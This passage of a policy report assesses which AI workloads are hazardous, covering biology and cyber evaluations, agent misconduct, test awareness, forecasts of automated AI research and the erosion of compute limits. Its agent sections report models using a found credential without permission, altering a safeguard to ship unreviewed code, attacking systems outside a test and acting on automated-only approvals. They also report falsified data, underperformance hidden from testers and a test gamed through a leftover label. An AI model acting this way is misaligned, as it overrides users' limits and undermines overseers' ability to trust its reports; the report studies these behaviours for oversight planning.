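Experts may be a greater concern than novices. A trained virologist already has the practical skills the volunteers lacked, and might need a model only for ideas or for designing something new. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the whole engineering process without people.

OpenAI uses four prediction tasks to test for this ability, and GPT-6 Astra fell short on all of them. In one, the model predicts which altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell will still assemble properly. Astra's predictions had a correlation of 0.528 with the experimental results, below the threshold of 0.600, and its predecessor scored 0.529. In another, the model predicts how small changes affect a human protein, and Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI acknowledges that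 it is hard to know where to set these thresholds. Even so, Astra was no better than its predecessor at the first task, although it was much better at breaking into computers.

Progress was more noticeable when the model could work as an agent. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the nonprofit SecureBio tested a version trained not to refuse requests. This version rebuilt specialised biological AI models from published papers, and the rebuilt models reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A general model that can build specialised ones makes it harder for the planner to separate the two kinds of biological workload.

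None of these tests measures what an expert could accomplish with the model's help. GovAI's article says that assessing many critical threats will require trials that are much harder to design than the novice study, and it calls for researchers to start piloting them. Until they do, nobody can say with much confidence whether the model gives experts dangerous uplift.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

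Agents can also cause harm that no user asked for, and this has already happened outside the laboratory. Earlier OpenAI models exploited systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra was not involved. The company treats the incident as much more serious than its agents' usual misconduct, and afterwards imposed strict controls on training and testing. AISI also refers to recent cases of models attacking real open-source software projects.

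In October 2026, US agencies led by CISA and the National Security Agency urged developers to strengthen their *sandboxes*, the isolated environments in which they test models, and to stop models from escaping. The guidance is voluntary (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

Breaking into another company's systems is serious but far from catastrophic, and most misconduct is much milder. To estimate how often misconduct happens, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had previously given to AI agents and replayed part of each one with GPT-6 Astra. Another model simulated the tools, so no real systems were at risk. A monitor then graded the agent's behaviour from 0 to 4, where level 3 meant behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

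GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3, or 0.063% of tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a secret credential and used it to read messages without asking permission. In another, Astra changed a safeguard so that it could release code nobody had reviewed. Neither model received a flag at level 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a wider harmful plan.

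Developers run agents on an enormous scale, and at a rate of 0.063%, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 level-3 flags. Most of the flagged actions would probably do little damage. But the same model can also break into well-protected systems, so a rare lapse could do much more harm than it would have a year earlier.

AISI tested for this combination. It gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 attempts (12%), the model attacked systems outside the challenge, and some of its actions targeted open-source software that other people would use. When AISI explicitly prohibited internet use, this happened in 2 of 500 attempts. The model usually obeyed a clear limit, but often did not infer one that a sensible employee would have recognised.

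Asking permission was not a reliable safeguard either. Astra often tried to ask the user before taking certain actions, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases it had recognised in its reasoning that the messages were automated.

### Models that suspect a test

All of these attacks took place in simulations, and the model often suspected this. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that the reasoning GPT-6 Astra wrote before acting mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high level of reasoning effort and 51% at the maximum. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's real tendencies, because Astra suspected tests so often and Apollo had so little time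 to examine it.

Suspicion could bias a result in either direction. A model may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is watching, which would make the test understate the hazard, or attack more freely if it thinks its targets are fake, which would make the test overstate it. AISI says this second possibility would considerably weaken its finding, and it is running further experiments to check.

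Those grounds are not enough to dismiss the finding, because a model that attacks only what it believes is simulated is still dangerous if it can be wrong. AISI notes that in previous security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then took unauthorized actions.

OpenAI's replay of coding tasks was somewhat more convincing to Astra, which showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them. Astra still had 57% fewer level-3 flags than its predecessor when OpenAI excluded the cases in which either model showed this awareness. The comparison between the two models is therefore fairly reliable, even if the absolute rate is not. However, this method detects a model's suspicion only if the model writes it down.

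### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

Test awareness is less of a problem when measuring skill. A model cannot take over a network by accident, so if it succeeds in a fair test, it must have the ability. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have had poor tools or too little time, or even have failed deliberately. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests without being detected when instructed to, and it describes its capability results as a lower bound.

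A success can still mislead if the test is faulty, as with AISI's setup error and OpenAI's leaked flaws. OpenAI also retired a test of protein design after finding that some versions of its model had used a label left in the software to work out how many correct answers there were. But testers can find such faults by reading the records of a successful run. They have much more trouble finding out what a model could have done but didn't.

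The evidence also arrives late. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it the following February. Developers also use new models before anyone outside the company can. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyber, and it was already tightening its internal controls on the model. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the week before its launch. A planner who relies on published results is judging models that may already be one generation behind those in the laboratories, and should treat a verdict of "not shown" as temporary.

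### Verdicts

The table gives a verdict for each workload on the earlier list. "Hazardous now" means the workload can cause severe harm, or produce a model that can, even when it runs as the developer intends. "Hazardous without safeguards" means the danger depends on whether refusals, monitoring or isolation are in place. "Not shown" means the evidence is insufficient to show a hazard, not that the workload is safe.

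| Workload | Verdict in December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier pre-training | Hazardous now | It can lead to a model with Critical cyber skills, which a thief could use without safeguards |
| Large-scale post-training | Hazardous now, if the starting model is strong | It teaches models to reason and act through long tasks |
| Automated AI research | Not shown | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra below its High level for self-improvement |
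| Agents for cyber operations | Hazardous without safeguards | AISI's and OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra |
| Biological design and advice | Not shown, but severe enough to justify safeguards | Novices with 2025 models gained little in the laboratory; nobody has properly tested experts |
| Removing safeguards from open models | Not shown | AISI's Zero Energy test covered only closed models |
| Agents outside their owner's control | Hazardous without safeguards | Real intrusions by agents that now have much stronger cyber skills; lasting independent operation is not shown |
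| Ordinary inference | Not shown | It includes little dangerous work once the other entries are set aside |

The judgment on biology is the most debatable. Someone who gives more weight to test scores than to the 2025 trial could reasonably call this work hazardous without safeguards, and OpenAI already treats it that way in practice. The disagreement matters more for choosing verification than for choosing safeguards, because a planner should hesitate to build an intrusive check for a hazard that may not exist yet.

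Whether cyber operations are already hazardous depends on who controls the model's safeguards. OpenAI's customers cannot turn off its refusals or monitoring, and the company gives fuller cyber access only to people it has approved. A government that runs its own model could remove all of these safeguards. If a treaty verifier can confirm only that an approved model is running, it should count large-scale cyber work as hazardous now. Before deciding otherwise, it would also have to check that the safeguards are running alongside the model.

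## Forecast which workloads will become hazardous, and when

Automated AI research is the most important workload to forecast among those still marked "not shown", because it could make the others hazardous sooner. In November 2026 outside evaluators estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. If that is right and continues, forecasts based on the old pace will give dates that are too late.

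### How AI research could speed itself up

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) gives a careful account of the feared mechanism. It reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 for AI company staff, officials, academics and forecasters.

AI research includes engineering, such as writing code, running experiments and fixing bugs, and scientific work, such as forming hypotheses, designing experiments and deciding which ideas should get compute. In the feared scenario, models take over a little of this work and make the staff perhaps 20% more productive. The company then finishes its next model sooner, and that model takes over more of the work and speeds up the one after it. If nothing interrupts the cycle, productivity reaches 10, then 100, then 1,000 times that of people working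 alone, and people stop taking part in the research. They would then understand less of what the company was building and have less time to react. Outsiders might notice nothing until the finished systems began to act in the world.

Several things could stop this. Each improvement might take so much more effort than the last that AI's abilities level off even while automation continues. AI might also automate only part of the work. If it made half of a ten-month project ten times faster and did nothing for the other half, the project would still take five and a half months, and even infinitely fast AI could not bring it below five. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. Or progress might keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so that research goes quickly but still depends on them. Compute could also limit progress, because researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and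 extra ideas help little if the chips are already busy.

Workshop participants could not agree on which of these would dominate, and Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the question in advance. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic sees a basic limit, while someone who expects fast progress sees poor software that the company will soon replace. When AI automates more tasks, the sceptic replies that those were the easy ones. Participants still broadly agreed that an extreme acceleration is possible and that preparation should begin now.

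### What faster research would do to the other hazards

If a hazard is limited only by general model ability, doubling the pace of progress halves the time until it arrives, for example from four years to two. Hacking fits this pattern fairly well because a computer can supply the practice targets and score the results.

Biology fits it less well. Toner and colleagues point out that some fields need large amounts of their own real-world data, and that even top experts often cannot plan an experiment until they have seen the previous result. Consistent with this, GPT-6 Astra did not improve on its predecessor at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble. A planner should therefore bring forward the forecast for expert biological design much less than the forecast for hacking.

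When stripping the safeguards from open models becomes hazardous depends on when somebody publishes a sufficiently capable one. If the lag of 6 to 10 months that AISI measured in 2025 still held, an open model with cyber skills comparable to Zero Energy's would appear between June and October 2027, counting from AISI's December 2026 report on Zero Energy. The lag could grow if the leading companies accelerate and keep their methods secret, or shrink if someone steals those methods.

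Agents outside their owner's control would need to carry out long projects without help, and that ability has the best-known trend of all.

### Extending the trend in task length

METR times human experts on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a person. The *50% time horizon* is the human completion time at which the predicted chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works on them. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

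METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the time horizon of the original GPT-4, from 2023, at about 3.5 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at 320 minutes. The horizon's doubling time depends on where the trend starts. It is 196 days counting from 2019, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024. METR used much longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

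If the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach the target of a 2,000-hour work year in July 2028. The target is 50 times as long, which takes about 5.64 doublings, or a little over 20 months.

Nobody knows whether a year is the right target. Toner and colleagues think highly automated research will probably require AI that can reliably complete tasks lasting several months or more. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes a stricter standard for automating coding. Kokotajlo's median requirement was an 80% chance of success on year-long tasks, down from three-year tasks a few months earlier. METR's figures from May, as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, put the 50% horizon at about 12 hours and the 80% horizon at about 1.5 hours. If that eightfold ratio still holds, today's 80% horizon is around five hours,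 and a work year is 8.64 doublings away.

| Doubling time | One-month tasks, 50% success | One-year tasks, 50% success | One-year tasks, 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | May 2027 | April 2028 | December 2028 |
| 3.6 months (latest figure) | July 2027 | July 2028 | June 2029 |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | August 2027 | November 2028 | December 2029 |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | December 2027 | November 2029 | July 2031 |

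The choice of doubling time moves the forecast date for year-long tasks at 50% success by 19 months. Errors in the starting time horizon matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human task times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation tried. At the latest doubling time, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by about four months.

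A more basic problem is that multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models moved through that easier range between 2023 and early 2025. This may account for some of the speed in the trends since 2023 and 2024, which would make the dates in those rows too early.

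The longest tasks are also the least reliable part of the measure. In the version released in January, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more. Metavert adds that reviewers who checked apparent AI successes on tasks of more than eight hours judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

The 196-day row is probably too slow, though. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

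### Measuring the speed-up inside a laboratory

The second method measures how much AI already speeds up the people who build it and extrapolates from that. This avoids guessing which task length would be enough.

This is surprisingly hard to measure. In an early 2025 METR trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used AI. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that some of the same developers now took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The true benefit may be much larger among the developers and tasks missing from the trial. Counting output is also unreliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

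METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most serious attempt so far. METR staff spent eleven weeks with internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The central result, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR settled on an estimate of about double, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

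*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is less certain than the headline suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

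Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling in the pace of progress to estimate how much help researchers must be getting. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from more training compute and better methods, so if compute grows at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the extra speed. They must arrive three times as fast if they used to supply half the progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

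Researchers also need compute for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiment compute matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling the rate with the same compute therefore takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, and Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold increase. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

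That match supports Cotra's argument only weakly, because METR's earlier trial showed that developers judge their own speed-up badly. A sceptic could also argue that if a tenfold gain in labour is implausible, METR has probably overestimated either the acceleration or AI's share of it.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, get a date from such figures by subtracting one from the speed-up, estimating how often the remainder doubles, and extrapolating that growth to the level they associate with full automation of coding. They prefer this to extrapolating time horizons, partly because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does.

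### Pooling expert judgement

Combining many people's forecasts works best when their mistakes tend to cancel out, but forecasters here often rely on the same evidence. Toner and colleagues also found that participants with strong views fell into two groups, one expecting rapid progress and the other an early plateau, so averaging their forecasts gives a date that neither group believes.

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent forecast, and it covers two milestones. A *superhuman AI researcher* exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A *top-expert-dominating AI* is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. Everyone in the group now expects the superhuman researcher to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance of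 a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

METR's assessment was the largest single influence on them. They read it as showing that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, and they used several methods to extend this to the superhuman researcher:

- A straight-line extension of the recent pace of progress gives July or September 2027.
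- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the speed-up that staff report gives mid-2028.
- The group's own simulation, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. The date moves later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026.

The agreement among these results is less impressive than it appears, because most of them depend on evidence from one company. The February date calls for particular caution. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the simulation had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate therefore means keeping the most extreme ones, which is correct if the estimate is right but selects the wrong runs if the true speed-up is 1.3. Lifland and colleagues say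 that they rushed the work and have reached no strong conclusions about why their model failed. Their 35–65% is a serious estimate, but it doesn't independently confirm METR's.

Others moved in the same direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Erdil's 20% before 2029, from the debate Patel hosted, is the most sceptical of these estimates. OpenAI aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

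The forecasts differ partly because they are for different events. An AI that can replace researchers, one that beats every expert and one that takes control could arrive in different years, so these numbers can't simply be averaged.

### The case for a slower arrival

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. They argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. A hospital that buys a better model still has to redesign jobs, decide who is liable for mistakes and persuade staff to trust it, however capable the model is. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence.

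Their other main point concerns the gap between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards successful attempts. It works well in coding and mathematics, where automatic tests can identify success. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good. If research needs both kinds of work, Amdahl's law applies, and rapid progress on the checkable tasks eventually stops speeding up research as a whole.

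There is good evidence for the gap. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

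*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For the same models at 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The paper's central figures for real internal work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at the latest growth rate it would delay the dates in the table by about a year and a half. The growth rate could matter even more, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

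The size of this gap is in dispute. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that horizons on companies' internal tasks were only two or three times shorter than on METR's, and that the difference was not growing rapidly. Naam's case also uses little if any data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration. Anthropic might be far ahead, or its progress might look less impressive on ordinary work. METR's assessment doesn't show which, because the doubling it found was on well-specified tasks.

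The argument that organisations adopt AI slowly is stronger for the economy than for the hazards that concern a verifier. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not delay an attacker who needs only a model and a target. It would also do little to delay automated research, since AI companies know their own models well and have strong reasons to reorganise around them. The argument about open-ended tasks is a better reason to expect automated research to arrive later, because research includes choosing what to investigate.

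### The forecasting record

Forecasts from the last two years have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario, was published in April 2025 and describes AI fully automating coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to 75%.

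The scenario's least accurate prediction was about how useful AI would be. The blog Second Thoughts includes a criticism that the speed-up from AI was only 17% of what was predicted, and a reply that AI companies' revenue, at first below the forecast, had since passed it. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Either usefulness rose very quickly in 2026 or one of the two speed-up measurements is badly wrong.

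Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 also looks too early. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that it was unlikely to come true, and only a few months remain.

Forecasts have more often underestimated than overestimated progress on checkable tasks. In early 2025, METR's trend gave a doubling time of about seven months, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. Extending that trend gave a prediction of roughly seven hours by November 2026, but the latest figure is around forty. METR has changed its tasks since then, but that probably doesn't explain a difference of more than fivefold. Redwood Research had expected horizons to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, and now puts the factor at around twenty.

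Forecasters also underestimated AI's effect on research. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In the spring, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had probably not yet caused a large acceleration. That may have been right at the time, since METR thinks that factors other than AI contributed to the faster progress of late 2025.

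Even careful forecasters revise their dates substantially. In the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he thought it likely in 2027. A planner who tied a schedule to any of these dates would have had to redo it within months.

### Three illustrative distributions

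The three distributions below are illustrations for planning, and no forecasting group has endorsed them. Each gives the chance that a superhuman AI researcher, as Lifland and colleagues define it, exists by the end of the year shown. They assume that no government or group of companies deliberately slows development.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2031 | End of 2036 | Later or never | Median |
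|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | 80% | 88% | 94% | 97% | 3% | Autumn 2027 |
| Middle | 25% | 45% | 57% | 72% | 88% | 12% | Mid-2029 |
| Long | 5% | 15% | 23% | 38% | 65% | 35% | Early 2034 |

The short distribution suits someone who accepts METR's estimate and expects the acceleration to continue. It follows the AI Futures Project's view that 2027 is the likely year, but leaves a 40% chance of a later date because that view depends heavily on one redacted assessment.

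The middle distribution is based mainly on the trend in task length. Its median is close to the table's date for year-long tasks at 80% success, using the latest doubling time. It is wide on both sides because the acceleration METR reports could bring the date forward, and the gap Naam describes could push it back by years.

The long distribution suits someone who finds the argument about open-ended tasks convincing. It reflects more scepticism than Erdil's forecast, which gave 20% for a more demanding event. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument gives no date, so the 35% for "later or never" is a judgement about how likely research is to depend on work that AI will still be unable to do in ten years. Even this distribution gives a 5% chance by the end of 2027.

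## Estimate how much compute a hazardous workload needs, and how fast that falls

Hardware checks work best on a workload that needs thousands of chips in one place, but developers keep learning to run the same workload with less compute. As they do, more people can afford to run it and a cheat can hide it more easily. Eventually it fits on equipment that no verifier watches, such as the clusters of up to sixteen H100 chips that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement leaves unmonitored. A check is useful only from when it is ready until the workload shrinks that far, so a check that takes five years to build is wasted if the workload will get there in four.

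### Reaching, reproducing and running a capability

The first developer to reach a capability usually needs the most compute, since it has to test many ideas before it finds one that works. Few organisations can pay for this, so a verifier looking for the first dangerous training run has few to check. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023, though some of that pays for serving customers.

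Reproducing a capability later takes less compute than developing it the first time. A later developer knows that the capability is possible, can copy published methods and may be able to learn from the first model's answers. Limits on training have to account for this decline for as long as they are in force.

Running a finished model for a hazardous task can take very little compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from repairs that had not yet reached users. If an AI chip rents for $3 an hour, $1,000 buys about 333 chip-hours, or less than two days on an eight-chip server. A limit on training would not catch this use. The test is stronger evidence of danger from open models than AISI's Zero Energy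 result, which covered only closed models. However, exploiting a flaw that someone has already repaired is easier than finding a new one.

Automated AI research needs far more compute, because the hazard comes from many copies working at once. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist if they all ran on cheap models. Even long after training an automated researcher had come to need little compute, a verifier could still look for large numbers of them running at once. This wouldn't catch someone who wants a few answers about a pathogen, because that will never take many copies.

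### How fast the requirement falls

*Algorithmic progress* means getting the same result from fewer FLOP, through better training methods, data or model designs. A common working estimate for language models is that the FLOP needed for a given result falls to a third each year, but this is rough because the leading companies keep their best methods secret.

Prices are easier to observe. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

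The cost falls fastest when a score is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. Estimates also vary greatly between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly declines of 3.23-fold and 24.5-fold on two mathematics benchmarks, and a range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold from another analysis.

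These figures describe the price of running a model, so a planner can't apply them directly to training. Roodman and Bye find that AI has become cheaper six times as fast as compute has. If that compares exponential rates, cheaper hardware explains a factor of only about 1.5 a year, which leaves a factor of about 8.5 a year for better methods, competition and other causes. A reader of the article pointed out that some of the remainder may be subsidy, since AI companies can sell at a loss. A developer can also train a small model for longer than usual, which raises the cost of training but makes every later answer cheaper.

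Algorithmic progress may be speeding up. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic's overall progress is already about twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. If algorithmic progress that used to give a threefold gain each year also doubled in speed, it would now give a ninefold gain. The evidence comes from one company, but it is a good reason not to treat threefold as the worst case.

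The lag between frontier models and open models indicates how soon other people get a capability in practice. AISI measured this lag at 6 to 10 months for cyber skills in 2025. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several general measures. Small models may do worse on long, messy tasks than their scores suggest. Even so, a verifier should not expect many years between the first dangerous model and one that people can run at home, unless governments restrict what developers release.

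### What happens to a fixed limit

Suppose a hazardous capability first appears in a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, the requirement falls tenfold every log 10 / log *g* years, or about every 2.1 years when *g* is 3. The table also shows a slower and a faster rate. It converts FLOP into chips at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, at which sixteen H100s perform 10²² FLOP in about a week.

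| Training compute needed | H100s for a 16-week run | If efficiency doubles yearly | If it triples yearly | If it rises tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 100,000 | Now | Now | Now |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,000 | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 | 10 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |
| 10²² FLOP | 1 | 16.6 years | 10.5 years | 5 years |

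A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore keep this capability out of reach for 6.6 years at the slow rate, but only two years at the fast rate. Scher and colleagues' ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would last longer but weaken in the same way. After five years of threefold annual gains, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much as a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. With tenfold annual gains, it would match a run of 10²⁹ FLOP.

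Governments could lower the limit as the compute needed for a hazardous workload falls. If that compute fell to a third each year, a limit that started at 10²⁵ FLOP would have to drop to about 4 × 10²² after five years, which four H100s could perform in 16 weeks. The rule would then cover many universities, hospitals and small companies, and the verifier would have far more sites to inspect.

Better chips also let a cheat perform the same number of FLOP with fewer machines and less money. If the price per FLOP falls 1.5-fold each year while better methods cut the FLOP needed threefold, the cost of a run falls 4.5-fold a year, or tenfold in about 18 months. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a job of fixed size takes up a shrinking share of the total.

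### Ways round a limit on pre-training

A limit on pre-training works well only if most of a model's ability comes from that stage. A developer could start with a permitted model and add skills through post-training. A rule that counts only the compute used to update the weights would miss much of the compute used in post-training.

Long reasoning at inference is another substitute, because a model can often do better on a hard problem by working longer. Someone who needs 20 answers about a pathogen could spend a thousand times the usual compute on each and still use very little in total. Running a million AI researchers this way would take far more compute, so long reasoning weakens limits most for hazards that need few answers.

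FLOP counts are also becoming a worse measure of how much agents can do. Inference depends on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. If both growth rates continued, a site limited to the same arithmetic speed could do nearly 1.8 times as much agent work a year later.

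A developer can also copy skills from a stronger model by training a smaller one on the stronger model's answers, a method called *distillation*. This saves the developer much of the original research and some of the training. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which draws on thousands of procurement documents, reports that China's military is buying models distilled from American ones or trained on American compute.

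Stealing a model's weights removes the need to train it. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) argued that China has more reason to steal AI now that the leading models give an advantage in hacking. China might also want the algorithms and the unwritten knowledge of how to train a model. Having these would reduce the compute it needs for later models.

### Replies in defence of compute limits

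Defenders can fix some of these problems by changing what they count. A limit could cover pre-training, post-training and the generation of training attempts together, with separate rules for large-scale inference. It could also use *effective compute*, the measure in METR's template, which adjusts FLOP for better methods. But to use this measure, a verifier would need to know how good the developer's secret methods are.

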